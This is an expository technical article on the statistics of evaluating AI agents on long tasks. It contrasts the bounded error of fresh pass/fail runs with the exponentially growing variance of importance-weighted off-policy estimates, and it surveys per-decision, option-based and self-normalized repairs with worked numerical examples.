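# Evaluation uncertainty and the length of agent tasks

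## What is estimated, and from which data

An AI agent is a program that works on a task in steps, repeatedly observing its situation and acting until it finishes or runs out of time. Evaluating an agent means estimating how well it does on average from a limited number of attempts, so the estimate is uncertain. A well-known result in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting for reward, is that the variance of certain estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Other estimates avoid this growth, so agents that work for thousands of steps can still be evaluated. Whether the growth occurs depends on what the evaluator wants to know and on whose runs supplied the data.

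### The agent, its runs and its score

Reinforcement learning models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts:

- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions $a$;
- a probability distribution $d_0$ over starting states;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
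- a reward $r$, a number that the agent earns at each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent itself enters as a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. One attempt at the task is an episode, the number of steps in it is the horizon $T$, and the full record of its states, actions and rewards in order is a trajectory. A trajectory's states and actions have the probability

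$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

An evaluator can often look up the agent's $\pi$ factors but almost never knows the environment's $P$ factors.

Agents built on language models fit this scheme only approximately. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as a series of exchanges in which the model receives everything written so far and generates a response, which may include reasoning and tool calls, and the environment returns the tools' output. The trajectory is all of that text in order. The agent does not see the whole state (there may be files it never opened), so strictly this is the partially observed version of the process. A step can be defined as a tool call or as a token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes, and the choice greatly changes the length of a run. The paper's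 60,000 runs average about 30 tool calls and about 400,000 tokens.

The score of an episode is the sum of its rewards. On a pass/fail task, every reward is zero except the last, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The evaluation estimates the policy's expected score, which is the average over infinitely many episodes.

If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, the estimates would vary. Their bias is the gap between their average and the true value, and their variance is their average squared distance from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the score. A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, as Miller (2024) recommends for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*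 that, under repeated sampling, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

### Fresh runs and other agents' records

The obvious source of data is the agent under evaluation, called the target policy. The evaluator has it attempt the task $n$ times and averages the scores. The literature calls this on-policy evaluation, though "fresh runs" is plainer. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the standard unbiased technique.

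The other source is trajectories already produced by a different agent, the behaviour policy. Off-policy evaluation uses these trajectories and corrects for the differences between how the two agents act. One approach fits a model of the environment to the trajectories and tests the target policy inside that model. Another, importance sampling, reweights the trajectories so that behaviour more likely under the target policy counts for more. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the first approach has low variance and the second has no bias.

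Medicine shows why evaluators accept the extra trouble of off-policy evaluation. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the example of estimating how a new policy for choosing between cancer treatments would affect mortality. A fresh run would mean treating patients by an untested rule, while data from the old rule already exist. The same difficulty arises in driving.

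The usual obstacle to evaluating language-model agents is money and time. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a software benchmark with long runs, cost more than 2,200 dollars for the most expensive of three models, and a team tuning an agent repeats such a pass after every change. The 242 evaluations in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), each of one agent on one benchmark, cost about 46,000 dollars in total, or about 190 dollars each. These tasks are still fairly short. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) discusses research agents that may work for days or weeks, and analyses a single run that produced almost 13 million tokens and deployed 79 sub-agents. Evaluators can afford few repetitions of a run that size, but records of earlier agents are already paid for.

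Hanna and colleagues showed that recorded data from a well-chosen behaviour policy can give an unbiased estimate with a lower error than the same amount of fresh data. The ideal behaviour policy depends on quantities that the evaluator does not know, so their method has to search for it. An evaluator who inherits old logs cannot choose the policy that produced them.

### The error of an average over fresh runs

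Take $n$ independent fresh runs of a pass/fail task, each with probability $p$ of a pass. A single score $X$ is 0 or 1, so $X^2 = X$, and its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, which gives

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error reaches its upper limit at $p = 0.5$, where it is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and half a point with 10,000. This limit does not depend on the horizon $T$. Each episode yields one number, 0 or 1, whether it takes 10 steps or 10,000, so two tasks with the same pass rate and the same number of runs have the same standard error. Length can change $p$, but no value of $p$ raises the standard error above the limit.

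The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues is a good check because its runs diverge in the way that leads people to expect noisy scores. They ran three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues with automatic pass/fail tests, and repeated each configuration ten times. Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. Yet the pass rate over the 500 tasks had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 to 1.8 points between repetitions. This is below the ceiling of $0.5/\sqrt{500}$, or 2.2 points, which still applies when small early differences grow into large ones within a run, because each run is scored 0 or 1.

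For an agent that passed 34.4% of the tasks, the formula gives a spread of 2.1 points, but the observed spread was 1.5. Miller splits the variance into a part that comes from which tasks are in the test and a part that comes from luck on each attempt. The observed spread is smaller because repeating the same 500 tasks shows only the luck. In Miller's worked example, with pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, so even endless repeats would remove only two-thirds of the variance. The rest shrinks only if the evaluator adds tasks. The tasks also have to be drawn independently. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for the grouping.

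Halving the standard error takes four times as many fresh runs. On the coding task in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), an evaluator would need about 21 runs of each version to detect a model upgrade, and between 39 and 113 to tell apart different agents using the same model. The formula also fails when $n$ is small. If an agent passes all of 20 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the agent's pass rate is known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, another standard formula for proportions, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20. Evaluators of long tasks often have only about 20 runs, but the formula would fail just as badly for 20 runs of a ten-step task.

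### Scores that add up over many steps

Task length affects how large the variance can be when the agent collects reward along the way. If each of the $T$ steps gives a reward between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and $T$, and its variance can reach $T^2/4$. This maximum occurs when the agent receives 1 at every step in half of its episodes and 0 at every step in the other half. If the rewards at different steps are independent, the variance is at most $T/4$.

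Going from 10 steps to 10,000 can therefore multiply the variance by a million. This growth is polynomial. Doubling the horizon multiplies the limit on the variance by four, whereas under exponential growth each added step would multiply the variance by some factor. Most of the increase comes from the larger scale of the total reward. With 100 runs, the standard error is at most 0.5 when the maximum total is 10 and at most 500 when it is 10,000, which is 5% of the maximum in both cases. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) argue that a fair comparison between short and long problems has to scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, they proved a stronger result about finding a nearly optimal policy, which is harder than scoring a given one. For finite numbers of states and actions,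 the number of episodes needed to find such a policy grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon.

For fresh runs, variance does not grow exponentially with length if the rewards have a fixed bound. Without that bound, it can. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 dollar and stakes everything on a fair coin $T$ times, doubling the money or losing it all. The expected final sum is 1 dollar for every $T$, but the variance is $2^T - 1$. The variance can grow this way because the score is a product with one factor per step and has no fixed upper limit.

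Even when the score has a ceiling, length can matter in a second way, through the relative error. The limit of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ applies to the absolute error, in percentage points. The relative error is the standard error divided by the quantity itself, which for a pass rate is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. With 100 runs and $p = 0.5$, the absolute error is 5 points and the relative error is 10%. If $p$ is instead 0.01, the absolute error falls to 1 point, but the relative error rises to about 100%. Which error matters depends on the decision. The absolute error is enough for judging whether an agent fails less than a tenth of the time, but not for distinguishing a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

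### Three meanings of "horizon"

So far, "horizon" has meant the number of steps in an episode. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) used the word in the same sense in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, where they named the exponential growth in off-policy estimates "the curse of horizon".

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses "time horizon" in a different sense. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of tasks. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions, and METR (2026) lists as a common misreading the belief that the measure shows how long AIs can work independently. The two senses can give very different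 results. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row takes a great many steps, but METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The third meaning comes from the discount factor. Discounting multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and over an endless episode these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the sum is 100, which researchers call an effective horizon of 100 steps even if the agent never stops. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 and its variance cannot exceed 2,500, however long the episode. An analysis can therefore look safe for unlimited running time only because discounting gives the later steps almost no weight.

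Three questions about the number of steps remain. The first is how it affects estimates from recorded trajectories, where an evaluator who reweights whole trajectories multiplies one factor per step. The second is how it affects estimates of rare outcomes, where a small absolute error can still be large relative to the probability being estimated. The third is how far short tests can predict long runs, since evaluators rely on short tests when a single run takes weeks.

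## How importance weights multiply

Importance sampling weights a recorded trajectory by a product with one factor per step. The variance of this product can grow exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on how much the policy being evaluated differs from the policy that generated the trajectory.

### Reweighting a trajectory

Let $\pi$ be the target policy, $b$ the behaviour policy and $G(\tau)$ the score of trajectory $\tau$. The target's expected score is a sum over all possible trajectories, each counted with its probability under $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing every term by the probability under $b$ gives

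$$\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[W(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big], \qquad W(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over the behaviour policy's trajectories, which the evaluator has, so the estimate is the mean of $W \times G$ over the $n$ records. It is unbiased as long as $b$ gives nonzero probability to every action that $\pi$ might take. This requirement is the minimal form of a condition called coverage.

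At first sight nobody could compute the trajectory weight $W$, because both probabilities contain the environment's unknown transition probabilities $P$. But the same factors appear above and below the line:

$$W(\tau) = \frac{d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} b(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

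*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the stopping probability also cancels if episodes can end at random. Only the action probabilities of the two policies remain, and these are often known.

The cancellation also holds without the Markov property. If an agent acts on everything it has seen so far, the history replaces the state $s_t$, and the probability of the next observation given that history cancels in the same way. The method therefore works for agents that see only part of their environment. But according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), the variance of methods that do not rely on a fully observed Markov state generally grows exponentially with the horizon.

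### A 60/40 policy and 50/50 records

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the policies ignore the state. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time. The target policy picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. Each A in a record contributes a factor of $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ to the weight, and each B a factor of $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

Under the behaviour policy, the mean of one factor is $(1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1$ and its mean square is $(1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04$. The steps are independent, so the means multiply. The trajectory weight has mean $1^T = 1$ and mean square $1.04^T$, which gives

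$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = 1.04^T - 1.$$

To isolate the effect of the weights, suppose that every episode scores exactly 1. The right answer is then 1, and the estimate is the average weight. The variance of a single record's weight is 0.48 at 10 steps, about 50 at 100 steps and $3.3 \times 10^8$ at 500 steps. With 10,000 records, the standard error of the estimate is 0.007 at 10 steps, 0.07 at 100 and about 180 at 500. With the same number of fresh pass/fail runs, the standard error would be at most 0.005 at any length.

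This growth is called the curse of horizon. The gambler is an extreme case, because when a policy that always picks heads is evaluated on records of a fair coin, each flip contributes a factor of 2 for heads or 0 for tails. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a less extreme case, in which the variance is 2.8 at 4 steps, 256 at 16 and 5.8 billion at 64, growing by a factor of about 1.43 per step.

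While the variance grows rapidly, the typical weight shrinks towards zero. An A and a B multiply the weight by $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, so the weight of a record with equal numbers of each falls by 4% per pair. A typical 500-step record has 250 of each, so its weight is $0.96^{250}$, or about 0.00004. The mean is still 1 because a few records have far more A's than usual. A record with 300 A's has a weight of about 24,000. Only about one record in 220,000 has 300 or more A's, but about half of the target policy's episodes do. The estimate therefore depends on trajectories that the target policy often produces but that rarely appear in the records.

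The pattern is general because the log of the weight is the sum of the logs of its factors. A sum of many similar terms is roughly normally distributed, so the weight is roughly log-normal. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) works out the case in which the log of each factor is exactly normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Since each factor must have mean 1, its log must have mean $-\sigma^2/2$. The typical weight after $T$ steps is then $e^{-\sigma^2 T/2}$, and its variance is $e^{\sigma^2 T} - 1$. In the 60/40 example, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.041. At 500 steps, these formulas give nearly the right typical weight but a variance roughly two and a half times too large, because the variance depends on rare, very large weights, for which the normal approximation is less accurate.

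### Why the estimate looks precise

An evaluator does not know the true variance and has to estimate it from the records, which fails badly at 500 steps. In a typical set of 1,000 records from the 60/40 example, the largest weight is about 80, and the average weight and the estimated standard error are both near 0.1. The true standard error is about 570. The evaluator would report a score close to zero with a narrow interval, even though the true score is 1, because the records are missing the trajectories that would have raised both the average and the estimated variance.

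Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, demonstrated the problem with a case equivalent to 100 steps of a 70/30 target judged from 50/50 records. As they increased the sample from 1 to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, but comparison with the known answer showed that it was misleading. They also proved that the flaw is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below the tolerance. The sample size needed for an accurate estimate, however, can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair. Their bound is too large to use (about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem shows that the test is flawed in principle but does not predict when it will mislead.

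A common alternative is the effective sample size, the number of fresh runs that would give the same precision as the $n$ weighted records. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) starts from a ratio of the two estimators' variances, which is hard to turn into a usable expression. Practitioners use an approximation instead:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

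The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single record has nearly all the weight. In an example from Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) about how long a software project takes, 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average with fixed weights, but Owen points out that the weights are not fixed, since the same trajectory determines both the weight and the score. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) makes a similar simplification in its derivation, treating the squared deviation of the score as unrelated to the weight.

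For large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. In the 60/40 example, 10,000 records of 100 steps are worth about 200 fresh runs. At 500 steps, the same division gives 0.00003, but the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never return less than 1. For a typical set of 1,000 records of this length, it returns about 2 to 4. Such a low value is a clear warning, unlike the small standard error, but it still greatly understates the problem.

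A low effective sample size is good evidence that the records are inadequate, but a high one does not prove that they are adequate. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case in which the records are spread evenly over a very large number of possible trajectories, while the target puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If a sample misses that one trajectory, all its weights are exactly 1/2, so its effective sample size is $n$, the best possible value, even though half of the target's behaviour is missing.

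### What holds when the steps depend on each other

In the 60/40 example no step affects any other, but in most environments an action changes the next state and therefore the later weights. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proved that the collapse and the exponential variance remain in such environments, under conditions on how the behaviour policy moves through the environment.

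Their rate depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let $c$ be the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \pi)$ between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits in the long run. In the 60/40 example, $c$ is about 0.0204 nats.

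Theorem 3 assumes that the behaviour policy's states and actions form an ergodic chain, meaning that the chain settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. It also assumes that the log of the action ratio is a continuous function of state and action. If the policies differ, then with probability one

$$W_T^{1/T} \to e^{-c}.$$

The weight of a trajectory shrinks roughly like $e^{-cT}$. The proof applies the law of large numbers to $\log W_T$ divided by $T$, which is an average of log ratios along the chain and converges to $-c$. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total score is at most $T$, which grows too slowly to offset the shrinking weight. The weighted score therefore goes to zero with probability one, even though its mean is the true value at every horizon.

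Theorem 4 turns this into a statement about variance. It needs two further assumptions. The chain must return to a central region of the environment at a geometric rate, and the log ratios must be bounded, which excludes actions that one policy takes and the other never does. Let $v$ be the target's true score and $Y = W_T\,G$ the estimate from one record. Beyond some horizon $T_0$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) \ge \frac{v^2}{4}\exp\!\left(\frac{T c^2}{8\,c_1^2\,\|B\|_\infty}\right) - v^2,$$

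where $c_1$ and $B$ are constants and functions that describe how the chain returns to its usual pattern. There is also an upper bound. If the mean squared action ratio never exceeds $M^2$ in any state, the variance is at most $T^2 M^{2T} - v^2$.

The proof starts with the probability $q$ that $Y$ exceeds $v/2$. Records with $Y$ below $v/2$ contribute at most $v/2$ to the mean, and the mean is $v$, so the other records must contribute at least $v/2$. Their average value is therefore at least $v/(2q)$, and the mean square of $Y$ is at least $q \cdot (v/(2q))^2 = v^2/(4q)$. The proof then shows that $q$ is exponentially small. For $Y$ to exceed $v/2$, the log weight must stay far above its expected path of $-cT$. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill rewrite the deviation from that path as the winnings in a fair game with limited stakes, plus a bounded remainder. By Azuma's inequality, a large deviation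 in such a game is exponentially unlikely.

The lower bound shows that the growth is exponential but can greatly understate its rate. In the 60/40 example, it guarantees growth of at most about 0.13% per step, while the true figure is 4%. The assumption of a settled chain also fits some agents poorly. If the state of a language-model agent is everything written so far, no state ever occurs twice in an episode. Growth can still be exponential without recurring states. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the mean squared action ratio is at least $1 + \delta$. Averaging over the last step, then the one before it, and so on, shows that the mean squared trajectory weight is at least $(1+\delta)^T$.

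*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) found the same problems in experiments on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control jointed bodies for up to 1,000 steps. The target policy had chosen 90% of the recorded actions and the other 10% were random, but importance sampling and its variants still gave unreliable estimates because the weights either vanished or had extremely high variance.

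### How many records are enough

Variance gives a pessimistic answer to this question. For a standard error of 0.1 in the 60/40 example at 500 steps, the formula calls for 33 billion records. Chatterjee and Diaconis asked instead how many samples make the estimate close to the truth with high probability. Their answer is roughly

$$n \approx \exp(L), \qquad L = \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_b),$$

where the divergence is now between whole trajectories and runs from the target to the behaviour policy, the reverse of the direction in $c$. $L$ is the average log weight of a trajectory that the target policy produces. If $n$ is well above $\exp(L)$, the average absolute error is small. If $n$ is well below it, the average weight will probably fall short of 1. "Well above" and "well below" are relative to the usual fluctuations of the log weight. The lower limit concerns the hardest case, and a constant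 score is hard enough to reach it, though some other scores may need fewer records.

The 60/40 policy is a special case of one of their examples. Its divergence per step is $0.6 \log 1.2 + 0.4 \log 0.8$, or 0.0201 nats. At 500 steps, $L$ is therefore about 10 nats and $\exp(L)$ is about 24,000.

| Steps | Typical weight | Variance of the weight | $\exp(L)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
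| 100 | 0.13 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | $3.3 \times 10^8$ | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ | $5.6 \times 10^8$ |

The last two columns both grow exponentially, the variance by 4% per step and $\exp(L)$ by 2%. The number of A's in a 500-step trajectory explains the difference. Typical records have about 250, but the target's own episodes have about 300, so the estimate needs records with around 300. The variance depends on the squared weights, so most of it comes from trajectories with even more A's, about 346. The target policy produces that many in fewer than one episode in 50,000. Such trajectories hardly affect a bounded score, so an estimate can be close to the truth without including any of them. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which the mean squared error is infinite but the average absolute error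 can still be moderate.

At 500 steps, the log weight of the target's episodes has a standard deviation of about 4.4, which corresponds to a factor of 85 in the weight. The threshold is therefore a wide band, from a few hundred records to about 2 million. Its centre is 24,000, so stopping there would be a mistake. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio of estimate to truth converges to 1 if and only if the weight of an episode drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with $n$. When the fluctuations are roughly normal, as here, $n$ has to exceed $\exp(L)$ by a larger factor than the fluctuations in the weight are likely to produce.

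In the example, with 24,000 records, about half of the target's episodes have a weight of at least $n$, and there is only about a one-in-ten chance that the records contain any such trajectory. The estimate will therefore usually be about half the true value or less. With 35 million records, only about a twentieth of the target's episodes have a weight of at least $n$. This sample is still only about a thousandth of the 33 billion records implied by the variance. Formal guarantees require far more records. Owen calculated that Chatterjee and Diaconis's bounds ensure 95% confidence only when $n$ exceeds $\exp(L)$ by a factor of more than $6 \times 10^{12}$. Their theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for choosing a sample size.

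### The accumulated difference between the policies

The number of steps affects $\exp(L)$ only through the divergence. Because the transition probabilities cancel, $L$ is the sum over steps of the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations the target policy reaches. A step at which the policies agree adds nothing to $L$ and multiplies the weight by 1.

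Suppose an episode has 500 steps, but the policies differ on only 10 of them, where one splits 60/40 between two actions and the other 50/50. The variance of the trajectory weight is then $1.04^{10} - 1 = 0.48$, the same as for a 10-step episode in which they differ at every step. Adding more steps on which the policies agree would not change the variance. Policies can differ this rarely when an agent's rule for one rare situation is changed, provided that the rest of its behaviour is identical.

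The variance also stays bounded when the policies differ at every step, if the difference shrinks fast enough as episodes get longer. When the target picks A with probability $0.5 + \delta$, the mean squared weight per step is $1 + 4\delta^2$, so it is enough for $\delta$ to fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A 51/49 split over 1,000 steps and a 50.1/49.9 split over 100,000 steps both give a variance of about 0.49.

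Chatterjee and Diaconis analysed a less artificial case, in which paths cross a square grid of $N$ by $N$ cells by moving only up or right. The behaviour policy moves up or right with equal probability at each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which only one route remains. The target distribution makes all complete paths equally likely. Every path has $2N$ steps, but the required sample grows only like $\sqrt{N}$. On a grid of 10,000 by 10,000, with 20,000 steps per path, $\exp(L)$ is about 44. The two ways of choosing a path are almost the same until the path gets near an edge, so their differences add up slowly.

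Short episodes can be hard to evaluate for the same reason. If the target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes one time in a thousand, the mean squared weight is 1,000 after a single step. The 60/40 policy takes about 176 steps to reach 1,000.

Statisticians have had a similar dispute about dimension, the number of unknown quantities in a problem. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, argued that "dimension" must be defined before the usual claim that importance sampling fails in high dimensions means anything. For the linear problems they studied, the computation needed depends on an intrinsic dimension, which measures how much the data change the starting distribution and can be small even when there are very many unknowns. González, Elvira and Míguez (2026), in *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference*, identified families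 of models, including some for sensors with a limited range, in which the error grows at most polynomially with dimension and sometimes does not grow at all.

None of this helps when the two agents differ by a constant amount at every step, as separately trained agents may well do. $L$ is then proportional to $T$, and the number of records needed to reweight whole trajectories grows exponentially with $T$. Weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it, or clipping the largest weights, can reduce the variance, though with drawbacks. Another option is to consider only policies "adjacent" to the one already in use, as *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* and other recent work do.

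## Partial repairs to trajectory weights

Several methods reduce the variance of trajectory weights while still multiplying one action ratio per step, and each helps on some problems. But when the two policies differ by a constant amount at every step, an exponential dependence on the number of steps usually remains in the variance or moves to the bias, the number of records needed, or the accuracy required of a supporting model.

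### Weighting each reward by the steps before it

The basic estimate multiplies the whole score by the weight of the whole trajectory. A reward earned at step 3 therefore carries the ratios of hundreds of later actions that cannot have affected it. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced per-decision importance sampling, which leaves out the later ratios. Let $\rho_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/b(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the ratio at step $t$ and $W_t = \rho_0\rho_1\cdots\rho_t$ the product up to that step. The estimate from one record is

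$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, W_t\, r_t.$$

Dropping the later ratios from each term keeps the estimator unbiased because it doesn't change the term's mean. In any state, the next action's ratio averages $\sum_a b(a \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s)/b(a \mid s) = 1$ under the behaviour policy, so the product of all later ratios also averages 1.

In the 60/40 example, suppose that each of 500 steps earns a reward of 1/500, so the score is always 1. Per-decision weighting cuts the variance of one record from 330 million to 1.7 million. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls from about 180 to 13, which is still too large to be useful when the true value is 1. The last rewards are still multiplied by almost the full product of per-step ratios, so the variance grows by nearly 4% per step at this length. A full trajectory weight reaches the same variance after 366 steps, so per-decision weighting extends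 the task length by only about 134 steps for a given variance.

Theorem 5 of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill bounds this variance from both sides. The lower bound needs the same assumptions as their Theorem 4 and holds beyond some horizon $T_0$. With steps numbered from 1, let $m_t$ be the target policy's expected reward at step $t$, and let $\kappa = c^2/(8c_1^2\|B\|_\infty)$ be the growth rate that Theorem 4 guarantees. Then

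$$\mathrm{Var} \ge \frac{1}{4\gamma^2}\sum_{t=T_0}^{T} m_t^2\,\big(\gamma^2 e^{\kappa}\big)^t - v^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var} \le \frac{T}{\gamma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (M\gamma)^{2t} - v^2.$$

Every step adds its own exponential term, which the discount factor and a small expected reward can shrink. According to Corollary 2, the variance stays exponential if $\gamma$ is above $e^{-\kappa/2}$ and the expected reward does not decay exponentially. The second condition holds if the reward function stays the same over time and has a positive long-run average. According to Corollary 3, the variance is of order $T^2$ if $U\gamma \le 1$, where $U$ is the largest action ratio in any state, or if the expected reward decays so quickly that $U\gamma \lim_T m_T^{1/T} < 1$.

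$U$ is above 1 whenever the policies differ, so the condition $U\gamma \le 1$ requires discounting. In the 60/40 example, $U$ is 1.2, so $\gamma$ can be at most 0.83, which gives an effective horizon of 6 steps. The upper bound in Theorem 5 allows a larger $\gamma$ here. It stays of order $T^2$ up to a $\gamma$ of about 0.98, or 51 effective steps. In both cases, the variance is under control because discounting has made the problem short.

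The repair changes nothing for most agent tasks, because their only reward is a pass or fail at the end. The sum then has a single nonzero term, and its weight is the full trajectory weight.

Precup and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly built environments with two actions, where the target policy chose the first action 80% of the time. Per-decision weighting was relatively efficient in the long run when the behaviour policy chose each action half the time. It was slow when the behaviour policy chose the first action only 20% of the time. The difference arises because the mean squared ratio per step is 1.36 in the first case and 3.25 in the second.

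### Treating several steps as one decision

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proved that the mean squared error of per-decision weighting can be of order $2^T$. They proposed reducing the number of factors in the product by using options, which are sub-policies that an agent follows for several steps, such as driving to a particular place. If both agents use the same options and differ only in how they choose between them, all ratios inside an option equal 1, and the weight has one factor per option. When every option lasts at least $J$ steps, the worst-case variance falls from order $2^T$ to order $2^{T/J}$.

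If the 60/40 choice came up only once every 10 steps, 500 steps would involve 50 choices, and the variance of the trajectory weight would be 6.1 instead of 330 million. The variance still grows exponentially with the number of choices. In a simulated taxi task with unreliable location readings, Guo and colleagues found that options of two or three steps lowered the mean squared error by about a factor of ten.

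They also split trajectories at points where the agent's state has the same distribution under both policies. In the taxi task, the passenger's starting place is random, so the taxi's location just after the pickup has the same distribution under either policy. An evaluator can then estimate the rewards before and after the pickup separately, without carrying the first part's weights into the second. This roughly halves the effective horizon, but the evaluator has to know that such a point exists. The first method's condition is also hard to meet, because two separately trained agents rarely consist of the same sub-policies.

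### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The basic estimate divides the weighted scores by the number of records $n$. Self-normalized importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\,G_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n W_i}.$$

A very large weight now appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, which dampens its effect. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded scores, so it cannot fall outside their range. If the score is bounded, the variance therefore cannot grow exponentially with task length.

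This repair introduces bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's score, which on average equals the behaviour policy's value. As the number of records grows, the estimate converges to the target policy's value.

A constant score hides this problem because the self-normalized estimate is then exactly right. Suppose instead that the score is the share of A's in the episode, which averages 0.6 for the target policy and 0.5 for the behaviour policy. Among 1,000 records of 500 steps, the highest share is typically about 0.57. The estimate cannot exceed that and is usually near 0.56. With 5,000 steps, the highest share is about 0.52, while the right answer is still 0.6. As episodes get longer, the estimate moves towards the behaviour policy's score, and its small variance does not reveal the error. Guo and colleagues proved that reducing the mean squared error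 by a constant factor can take on the order of $2^T$ records, so the required sample size can now grow exponentially with episode length, as the variance did before self-normalization.

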